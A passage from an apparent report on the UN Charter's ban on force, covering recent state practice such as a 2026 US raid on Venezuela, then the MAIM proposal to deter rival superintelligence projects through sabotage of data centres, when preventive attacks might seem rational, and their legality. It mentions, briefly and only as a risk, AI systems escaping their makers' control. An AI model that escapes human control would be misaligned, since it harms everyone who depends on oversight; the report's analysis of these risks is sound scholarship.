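Some of Franck's best evidence concerns the superpowers' conduct in their own regions. In 1965, as American troops occupied the Dominican Republic, President Johnson said the goal was to prevent "another Communist state in this hemisphere". Three years later the Soviet ambassador told the Security Council that the invasion of Czechoslovakia was a matter for the socialist countries alone. Franck also noted that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had called the Cuban blockade "anticipatory" self-defence, the argument the State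 Department's lawyers were trying to avoid.

Louis Henkin of Columbia University replied the next year that it was too early to declare Article 2(4) dead. He agreed that it was in a grave condition, but thought it had still served its purposes of setting a standard of behaviour and deterring breaches. Breaches alone do not show that the rule has failed, because the attacks it deterred do not appear in the record of wars.

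Henkin believed that governments weigh what they would gain from a breach against what they would lose, and that they are usually better off obeying the law. This is plausible, but it also supports much of Franck's argument. A great power that thinks its survival is at stake expects to gain the most from a breach, so on Henkin's account the rule is weakest in the cases most relevant to this report.

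Lawyers still disagree about when the prohibition on force began to weaken. Terry, in *The Abandonment of the Ban on the Use of Force*, dates this to the late 1990s, when Western states began intervening without the UN Security Council's approval. If he is right, Franck was nearly thirty years early when he declared the rule dead in 1970. Ginsburg (2022), in *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law*, thinks the rule was fairly healthy in 1970 and describes such declarations as premature obituaries. He wrote soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when 141 states had just condemned the invasion. But a later declaration could still be right even though earlier ones were premature.

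### Why a bad excuse can support a rule

The ban on force is customary law as well as a treaty rule. Customary law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, so enough wars would seem to undo the customary ban.

The International Court of Justice gave the standard answer in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the Contra rebels and mining its harbours. An American reservation about multilateral treaties kept the Court from applying the UN Charter directly, so it decided the case under customary law. It held that a customary rule can survive violations if states generally comply and treat departures as breaches. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, even if the exception does not apply. The Court rejected the American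 claim to be defending El Salvador and ruled against the United States.

Suppose a driver runs a red light and tells the police it was amber. He may be lying, but he accepts that drivers must stop at red. A driver who says traffic lights do not apply to him rejects that rule.

A state that offers a legal excuse for using force also gives others a claim to check. Inspectors could test the claim that Iraq had forbidden weapons, and Russia's claim of genocide allowed Ukraine to take Russia to the International Court of Justice. A state that gives no legal reason avoids this scrutiny, but it also gives other states no idea where it would stop.

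The Court's reasoning has a weakness, however. If every breach that a government tries to justify counts as support for the rule, a government could strengthen the law by invading a new country each year and offering a legal justification each time. The theory needs some observation that would count against it, and the best candidate is a great power that stops giving legal reasons for using force.

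Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, see bad excuses for using force as evidence that the law still influences states, but also think that repeating them weakens its legitimacy. If other states keep accepting a bad excuse from a great power, more states will learn to use it. An exception that other states come to accept can change customary law, so their reaction matters as much as the attacker's justification. No state can change customary law alone. The text of Article 2(4) changes only if members amend the Charter, which requires the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

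### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked military sites in and around Caracas while its special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. The operation lasted less than half an hour. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people had died. The Americans flew the couple to New York to face drug and weapons charges, and President Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela for the time being.

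American officials called this law enforcement. Rubio said the strikes had protected the people carrying out an arrest warrant. But Article 2(4) has no exception for arrests. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* notes that after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council, with American support, asked Israel to make reparation.

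The United States had tried harder to justify its 1989 invasion of Panama, in which it captured General Manuel Noriega. It claimed the consent of Panama's elected government and pointed out that Noriega's forces had killed an American serviceman. The UN General Assembly still called the invasion a "flagrant violation of international law". Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) adds that the American government did not use the restoration of democracy as a formal legal ground for invading Panama, or Grenada in 1983, because it feared that other countries would use the same argument. Concern about precedent therefore limited the legal claims the United States made, though it did not prevent either invasion.

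There was little sign of that concern in January 2026. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the rest of the executive branch, wrote an opinion in December and released a redacted version after the raid. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, the lawyers accepted that the operation would be a use of force. They reported that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as "a direct or imminent threat to U.S. forces" and acknowledged that Venezuela had a right to defend itself. They declined to decide whether the operation would break international law, reasoning that international law did not restrict the president as a matter of American law.

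The lawyers wrote in the memo that they did "not reach the question" of whether the operation complied with international law. That makes it hard to accept the summary by Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, that the memo argued the operation did comply. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) also found that the lawyers had avoided the issue. It argued that Trump could have made a legal case, and that ignoring international law was more dangerous than bending it as earlier presidents had done.

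The Heritage Foundation's *Was Trump’s Maduro Operation Illegal?* offered a defence that the government had not made. The United States recognised Edmundo González as the winner of Venezuela's 2024 election, so removing Maduro was arguably not an attack on the country's "political independence". But international law generally treats whoever controls a country as its government, however they came to power. The United States also undermined the argument by working afterwards with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of González.

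The United States, otherwise silent, had told the Security Council in October 2025 that the drug cartels' activities amounted to an armed attack, which was its excuse for sinking boats in the Caribbean. Drug trafficking has never counted as an armed attack, but the United States was at least claiming self-defense under Article 51.

The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* treats the June 2025 bombing of Iran, the raid on Caracas and the 2026 war with Iran as one escalating pattern. That reasonably describes the violence, but not the legal excuses offered for it. The United States sent the UN Security Council a self-defence letter five days after the 2025 bombing, offered almost no legal justification for the Caracas raid, and then sent another letter ten days into the 2026 war. So far the near-silence on Venezuela looks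 more like a lapse than a settled policy. Given the ten-day delay in 2026, though, legal reasons probably had little influence on the decision to attack Iran.

Other governments' reactions may be the more worrying part. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) compares them with the arguments over Iraq, when France and Germany openly opposed an ally and many states appealed to the Charter. Brazil, China and South Africa called the raid on Caracas unlawful, while Argentina, Israel and Paraguay supported it. The European Union stated that members must uphold the Charter but didn't mention who had broken it. German Chancellor Merz called the legal assessment "complex". At the Security Council, however, the 125-member Non-Aligned Movement was among those that identified a violation, which makes it very hard to argue that states have accepted a new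 exception to the prohibition.

### Greenland and the president's view of the law

Four days after the raid, reporters from The New York Times asked Trump what could restrain him abroad. He replied, "My own morality", and then, "I don't need international law." He partly retreated when a reporter asked whether his administration had to abide by international law, saying that it did, but that this depended on the definition (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks with Reporters from the New York Times*, 2026).

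He also said China could not cite Venezuela as a precedent for seizing Taiwan, because Taiwan was not sending drugs and criminals into China. He said any country had the right to act against a threat. This is a kind of legal argument, since a leader who thought no rules applied would have no reason to distinguish the two cases. But a rule that lets a state use force against drugs and migration would permit many wars.

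Leaders have talked like this before. Bethmann Hollweg, for example, pleaded necessity in 1914. Remarks in an interview are weaker evidence than a government's formal letters to the UN, which other states can cite against that government.

In the same interview, Trump said he wanted to own Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom, because ownership was "psychologically needed for success". He would not say whether he would use force, but thought it would not be necessary. Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as attacks, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Whither International Law After Iran and Venezuela?* (2026) points out in connection with Greenland. A demand to hand over the island or face invasion would clearly be a threat, but it is debatable whether refusing to rule out force is one. Two weeks after the interview, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said he would not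 use force.

A claim of self-defence for invading Greenland would have been hopeless. One of the reporters reminded Trump that a 1951 agreement already lets the United States reopen its old bases there and send as many troops as it likes, and he agreed. An invasion could therefore have gained the United States only ownership of the island, and no reading of Article 51 allows a state to keep territory it has taken by force.

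Some other governments have written down whether and when they would strike first. Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy allows counterstrikes on enemy territory but rules out striking before an armed attack has occurred. A 2022 North Korean law permits nuclear use if the leadership judges that an attack with weapons of mass destruction is imminent. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan if peaceful unification becomes impossible, but China regards Taiwan as an internal matter to which Article 2(4) does not apply. None of these texts contains a general right to attack a rival because it is growing stronger.

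### Conquest since 1945

The best evidence that the prohibition works comes from wars of conquest. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro counted about one conquest every ten months from 1816 to 1928, and about one every four years after 1948. A state's chance of losing territory to conquest in an average year fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent. Part of that fall reflects the larger number of states, but the number of conquests per year also fell by more than three-quarters.

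The political scientist Dan Altman argued in 2020 that conquest had changed more than it had declined. States had almost stopped trying to conquer whole countries, but they still seized small areas, often empty or thinly defended, and hoped that the owner would not fight for them. On this view, states limited their seizures more to avoid war than out of respect for borders. China's bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea fit his description well.

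Counting conquests cannot settle this dispute, because a state would take small pieces of territory whether it feared condemnation or war. Hathaway and Patrick accept that nuclear weapons and trade also made conquest less attractive after 1945, but argue that law still shaped what governments expected of one another. They also point out that no UN member has disappeared through conquest, and that when Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990, a broad coalition drove it out.

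The prohibition has restrained other kinds of force much less than it has restrained the seizure of land. Hathaway and Patrick find that states have often tolerated interventions to topple unfriendly governments, raids on terrorists and strikes on weapons programmes. Ginsburg draws a similar line between seizing land, which other states nearly always reject, and changing a regime, where the norm is less clear. Preventive attacks mostly fall on the tolerated side of that line, so a government that bombs a rival's laboratories and then withdraws can expect a milder response than one that annexes a province.

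Hathaway and Patrick warned in August 2025 that a settlement in Ukraine might leave Russia in control of much of the land it had taken. If other states came to recognise that land as Russian, they would weaken the ban on taking territory by force, which is the part of the prohibition that has held up best.

### Preventing wars, shaping them and raising their price

The prohibition on force could restrain a great power in three ways, and the evidence for each is very different. The first is by preventing a war altogether. Apart from wars of conquest, there is little evidence that it has done this when great powers felt threatened. Even Kennedy's lawyers, who worked hard on the law, could probably have defended an air strike on Cuba.

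Law more clearly affects how governments fight and explain their wars. Kennedy waited for a regional vote before ordering the quarantine, and Britain and the United States spent months seeking a second resolution on Iraq, which gave inspectors time to work. Putin recognised two separatist republics days before he invaded so that he could claim to be defending allies. Law can have this influence even when a government openly disregards the Charter. The American lawyers who set the Charter aside in the Venezuela memo still insisted that the troops obey the law of armed conflict. Just Security attributes this to their office's earlier opinions, under which the exception that shields soldiers from criminal liability covers only acts that are lawful under that body of law.

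The third effect is on the consequences a state faces for using force. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, which deprived the invasion of its planned northern front. Most Turks opposed the war, so law was at most one reason among several for the refusal. In 2022 Western governments imposed severe sanctions on Russia, and even its closest partners limited their support. According to Ginsburg, Kazakhstan refused to send troops, Belarus let Russia use its territory but sent no soldiers, and China quietly enforced some of the sanctions.

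But the consequences of breaking the rule are uneven. China has also bought Russian oil that other countries refused to buy, and War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, adds that many countries' economic ties with Russia have softened the consequences of its invasion. The United States faced very few consequences for attacking Venezuela. Hathaway and Patrick suspect that this double standard may even have helped the rule to last, because powerful states could accept a law that seldom did them much harm. The arrangement serves other states poorly. Verbruggen (2026), in *International law*, reports that experts do not regard the attack on Venezuela as the end of international law and still see value in a coordinated response. Hathaway and Patrick would like middle powers from every region to form a group of "Friends of the Charter" and hold larger states to account. Such a group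 would have to include some of the American allies that would not name the United States in January as the country that attacked Caracas.

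## The proposal to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The others would sabotage the project, or threaten to, and a government that expected this would have less reason to race. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that helped keep the nuclear powers from attacking each other during the Cold War.

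*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, explains why those who proposed deterrence by sabotage thought a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival. A rival that kept control of it might develop weapons that nobody else could resist. They compared such a state to the Conquistadors and its rivals to the Aztecs. A rival that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger every country, including those that had no part in building it. A rival's promises can address only the danger of domination. A government might trust a rival not to abuse a superintelligence and still want to stop the project because it doubted that anyone could control the result.

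The sabotage could range from espionage and cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought sabotage would be easy enough that MAIM already described relations between the AI powers. They also recommended MAIM as a policy, alongside controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and investment to stay competitive. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the debate has sometimes confused the forecast with the recommendation. Governments may well end up threatening each other's data centres even if doing so is a bad idea.

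In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe states "preemptively" sabotaging AI projects that they see as imminent threats to their survival. In the older terminology, most such attacks would be preventive, because no attack is imminent while the AI is unfinished. The White House used "preemptive" in the same overly broad way in 2002.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM would need support to remain stable. It recommends that governments spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that companies build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also need ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, preferably through inspections as well as spying.

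Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work should not give its AI projects the best possible cybersecurity, because rivals who can spy on a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less reason to bomb it. This policy would be hard to defend to voters. It also conflicts with the rest of the strategy, since security weak enough to let in foreign spies could also let terrorists steal the AI.

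### When an attack would seem worth the cost

Superintelligence would create an unusually severe commitment problem. Russia in 1914 could not guarantee that it would show restraint in 1917, but other powers could still have resisted it. If superintelligence gave a state a decisive strategic advantage, by definition nobody could resist that state, so it would lose nothing by breaking its earlier promises.

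As a possible way round this, Delaney considers having the United States write into its AI's specifications that the system must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to believe that the rule worked and that no version of the AI existed without it. He notes that even a dominant United States might decide that subduing China was not worth it, but Chinese leaders could hardly stake their country's survival on that.

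The inequality from the 1914 example gives a rough idea of how sure a fearful government would have to be before it attacked. Keep p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and suppose a rival may complete a superintelligence next year. Success would cut the government's chance of winning a later war by 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.1, and failure would leave it unchanged. If the government thinks the chance of success is q, it expects an average fall of 0.5q and fights when

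0.6 + 9 × 0.5q − 1 > 0.1C

If the losses from war are C = 3, a government is better off fighting once q exceeds about 16 per cent. If they are C = 20, twice the value of the prize, q must exceed about 53 per cent. A government that expected small losses might therefore attack even if it thought the project would probably fail. Even ruinous losses would not deter a government that thought the project somewhat more likely than not to succeed.

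These figures depend on how bad life under the rival's superintelligence would be, because the formula allows outcomes worse than losing the whole prize. If losing the whole prize is the worst outcome, the threshold at C = 3 rises to about 26 per cent, and at C = 20 the government never attacks, because surrender would hurt it less than war. The threshold at C = 20 therefore applies only to leaders who expect something worse than total defeat, such as the destruction of their country, as some people who fear superintelligence do.

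The model also treats war as decisive, whereas a strike on data centres may only delay the rival, because the engineers and their knowledge would probably survive. With δ = 0.9, delaying a permanent loss by a year is worth only a tenth as much as preventing it. The delay could be worth more if the attacker used it to catch up or to negotiate a limit on both sides. Sabotage may also cost far less than a war, so a state may be more tempted to attempt it for a small gain. But the attacker might have to repeat it, as Israel and the United States did in Iran eight months after the strikes of June 2025.

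### Objections to MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply to their critics is that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. If they are right, MAIM should be compared with unmanaged threats of sabotage, and showing that it would be dangerous is not enough to reject it. Several objections suggest, however, that the measures would not make MAIM stable.

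One problem with the proposal is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond if someone crosses it. The obvious red line is AI that speeds up AI research by doing the research itself, but this would probably develop gradually. A state could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival a clear occasion to act.

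Delaney, who collected arguments from both sides, replies first that uncertainty can also deter. Russia does not know which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The second reply is that a state can show its limits by starting with minor sabotage and escalating gradually. Both are fair points about deterrence in general, but a government that misjudges its rival's patience under MAIM may find its own territory under attack, which is worse than losing one jet to NATO.

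Governments may also be unable to tell how close a rival is. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which programs run in it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring them would expose a state's military and economic secrets. Their chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

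Delaney replies that the United States probably cannot secure its AI projects well enough to stop China from following their technical progress. He also expects AI to advance over months or years, which should give China time to notice. If it advanced much faster, China might miss its chance, and if it advanced much more slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead to be dangerous.

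This answer is reasonable for test results and computer code but poor for their consequences, and Delaney himself says that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than spying on its development. Chinese spies could obtain every test result of an American model and still not know whether it would lead to military dominance. In Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes, mistaken attacks also become more likely as preventive attacks become more effective. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts the ease of sabotage in MAIM's favour, but by Monteiro's reasoning that ease would also make a mistaken attack more likely.

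Mazarr's most practical objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack could also bury its data centres or spread a model's training across many places.

Delaney answers that computing power is still highly concentrated, and that moving it underground would take money and time, during which a rival might catch up. A saboteur might also succeed without stopping the project, if it persuaded the other side's generals that it had tampered with their model and they no longer trusted it in war. These arguments probably hold for the next few years, but the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to disperse and hide their projects, as Iraq did after the raid on Osirak. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent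 the attack, so MAIM might reward states for racing to superintelligence in secret.

An attack could also lead to nuclear war. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and AI data centres are so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack might look broader than its planners intended. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards. The Cold War stayed cold because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side would plan to strike first.

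Delaney replies that China would start with cyberattacks, which states already carry out regularly, and that this would leave time for talks. He argues that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. He admits that American hawks might see giving way as weakness and get their way.

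The closest historical parallel to a successful MAIM threat is the Soviet Union's threats against China in 1969. Those threats helped bring China into talks, but changed its diplomacy much more than its weapons programme.

### How likely an attack is

The fullest study of when fear of AI might lead to an attack comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND later issued as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its authors are more interested in politics than in technology. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables:

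- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work;
- what those ways would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, counting extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

The inequality has terms for the size of the shift and the cost of war. It assumes that war works and that a stronger rival will exploit its strength as far as it can, so it has no term for how inevitable a conflict is. This omission matters for AI. One reason governments let such shifts pass, as Britain did when the United States overtook it around 1900, is that they do not expect the rising power to use its strength against them.

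Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect that it will arrive quickly and that the first state to have it will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, states that are behind will have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

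They analysed three scenarios and judged that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. MAIM is mainly about the opposite case, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. The leader might be more tempted to attack because it would already know what AGI could do and might have better weapons because of it, while a state that had fallen behind would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. The nearest precedent is the American atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not fight to keep. This supports their view that war is unlikely, though it is only one case.

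Delaney takes the danger more seriously. He estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. He assumes that the United States leads and that China is the state that might resort to sabotage, although he thinks Russia may have more reason to because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. His estimate is the product of three probabilities. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

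Delaney's figures also give a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage to American AI and the United States does not back down. This outcome is the most likely to end in war, although the United States might instead rebuild or respond with cyberattacks of its own. It is only somewhat less probable on these figures than the outcome he calls MAIM. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and he says that they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

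Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful. The three risks are losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. They do not expect states to start a preventive war readily. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and they think policymakers without concrete evidence of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

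These doubts would weaken if AI were visibly improving fast. Rendall and colleagues think a state might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They also worry about less direct routes to war. Nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so the two sides could judge the balance of power differently and both go to war expecting to win. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in fighting.

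Mazarr thinks a sudden shift is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so no single moment would let one state impose its will on everyone. He reports that most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. This is evidence of what leaders think now, and Mazarr accepts that one dramatic breakthrough could change their views.

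On this evidence, a war fought only to stop an AI project seems unlikely at present. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because it is cheaper, deniable and already common between these governments. A war over Taiwan in which fear of falling behind in AI made compromise harder also looks more likely than a sudden peacetime strike on data centres.

### Nuclear deterrence and what leaders believe

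Whether a lead in AI could be decisive depends heavily on whether AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon, who developed the model behind the inequality, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that it could not. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, or shoot down nearly everything that survived, and it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even if AGI made a state far richer and stronger in conventional weapons, that state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country.

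If Fearon is right, the fall of 0.5 in the worked example is much too large for a war between nuclear powers, and most of the motive for a preventive attack disappears. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons or turn societies against themselves. Rendall and colleagues are not sure anyone can know the limits of a superintelligence, and they repeat a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason for modesty, but it does not show that a superintelligence could easily find a hidden submarine.

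Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, replies that governments act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, leaders who fear that a rival will soon be capable of one may attack to prevent it. German leaders in 1914 acted on the mistaken belief that the war would be short.

A RAND exercise gives this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised the American government after the development of an "AGI". Those who thought that being first would bring an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants faced none of the consequences of a real decision, but they gave different advice on the same scenario because of what they believed about the technology.

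RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that experts who persuade governments to take powerful AI seriously may also be making a preventive attack more likely. He calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, and says that the usual answer, that governments should be told, is open to doubt. Telling them is still probably better, since leaders who learned about the danger late would have less time to think.

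Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A state can make the attack likely to fail by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, or it can make peace more attractive, for example by being open about its work or sharing the technology. Threatening retaliation works best against an attack that everyone can trace, such as a missile strike, and much less well against a cyberattack or an accident that may have been sabotage.

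Most of the RAND researchers put protection first. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also centres on resilience and includes mutual pledges not to attack.

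Protecting data centres from attack conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which deters racing only as long as rivals can sabotage each other's data centres. If the main danger is war between nuclear powers, hardened data centres look sensible because they make an attack less rewarding. They look much worse if the main danger is an AI that its makers cannot control, because nobody outside the country could stop it.

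Building the protection could also provoke an attack, because a rival that saw its target moving underground would know that its chance to strike was ending. Rubio used this argument about Iran in March 2026, when he said the country was approaching a "line of immunity". States could reduce this risk by hardening their data centres early, while few leaders think that AI is about to become decisive, or by hardening them at the same pace as their rivals.

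### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, within days of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The attacks caused structural damage, cut power (Fortune, 2026) and disrupted about 60 cloud services (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). Amazon expected a prolonged recovery.

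It is less clear how deliberate the attacks were. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the site did work for the American military, but Amazon said the drones did not hit that site directly. AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) noted that stray weapons were also landing on Gulf cities. Two direct hits on other Amazon buildings make an accident unlikely, and *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reported that Iran later threatened other data centres in the region.

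That article called the attack possibly the first on such facilities in wartime, and a sign of how important AI was to the American campaign. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that analysts saw the attack as a new kind of war. The strikes support MAIM's assumption that data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage. They also make such attacks less novel, which weakens one of Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would try one.

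Iran's strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and the reported harm was to businesses that used the cloud, not to the training of an advanced model. It hit sites in two small countries across the Gulf that have no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on the leading American or Chinese AI projects would mean striking the home territory of a nuclear power.

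## What the law would say about attacking an AI project

The example of Arland and Belmark, the invented neighbours who quarrelled over bridging equipment, can also show how the law on striking first would apply to AI. Suppose Belmark's spies report that Arland is six weeks from completing an AI system, and Belmark's government believes the system would give Arland a decisive strategic advantage. Arland has made no threats. The two governments have not signed a treaty on AI but are still discussing one. Belmark is considering a missile strike on the data centre where Arland is training the system.

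### Whether there is an armed attack

Building the system is not an armed attack. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. Some governments cited that holding when the International Court of Justice (1996) gave its opinion on nuclear weapons. Others objected that it concerned only the possession of weapons, not their use. That objection doesn't help Belmark, because Belmark is complaining that Arland will soon possess the system.

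In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen reach a similar conclusion about a real rivalry. They think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. Their view is more persuasive because they were looking for lawful ways to slow China down.

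Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law covers how wars start and how they are fought but neglects states' peacetime military preparations. This gap leaves Belmark with few legal grounds for complaint until very late, but it does not entitle Belmark to use missiles in the meantime.

An attack is not imminent just because Arland's system is nearly finished. Neither the strict reading of Article 51 nor the imminence reading would let Belmark strike on this evidence. The last-window reading helps Belmark more, because this may be its last chance to defend itself. But that reading also requires Arland to have resolved to attack, and Belmark's spies have learned only that Arland's engineers are making progress.

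Belmark's best argument is that it makes no sense to wait for hostile intent when the threat is a decisive advantage. A country can often survive an army's first blow and fight back, so it can wait for signs of an attack. Belmark could not fight back against Arland's system, and Arland could decide to attack on the day the system was finished, even if its leaders sincerely wanted peace until then. If Belmark has to wait for that decision, its right of self-defence will be useless by the time it applies. Belmark could also point out that in 1996 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state may use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake.

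The argument is serious, but it probably fails. It would justify too many wars, since the Soviet Union could have used it against the United States in 1945. It also depends on several predictions. Suppose Belmark sees a 70 per cent chance that Arland will finish the system, a 50 per cent chance that it will then prove decisive, and a 40 per cent chance that Arland will then attack. The chance of an attack is then only 14 per cent. The open question from 1996 doesn't help the argument either, because it concerned which weapons a state might use in self-defence, not whether a state could act in self-defence without an armed attack.

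Accepting Belmark's argument could also make Belmark less safe. A missile strike is an armed attack under any definition, so if Arland saw Belmark's crews preparing one, Arland would have a better claim to strike first than Belmark had.

### Talks, targets and necessity

Even if Arland had resolved to attack, Belmark would have to show that only force could stop the attack. Six weeks is long enough to publish the evidence, ask for inspections, offer to pause Belmark's own AI work and go to the Security Council. Belmark could fairly reply that Arland might use talks to gain time. If Arland refused all inspections and was days from finishing, Belmark's claim that it had no alternative would be much stronger. But necessity is a limit on self-defence, so proving necessity cannot make up for the lack of an armed attack.

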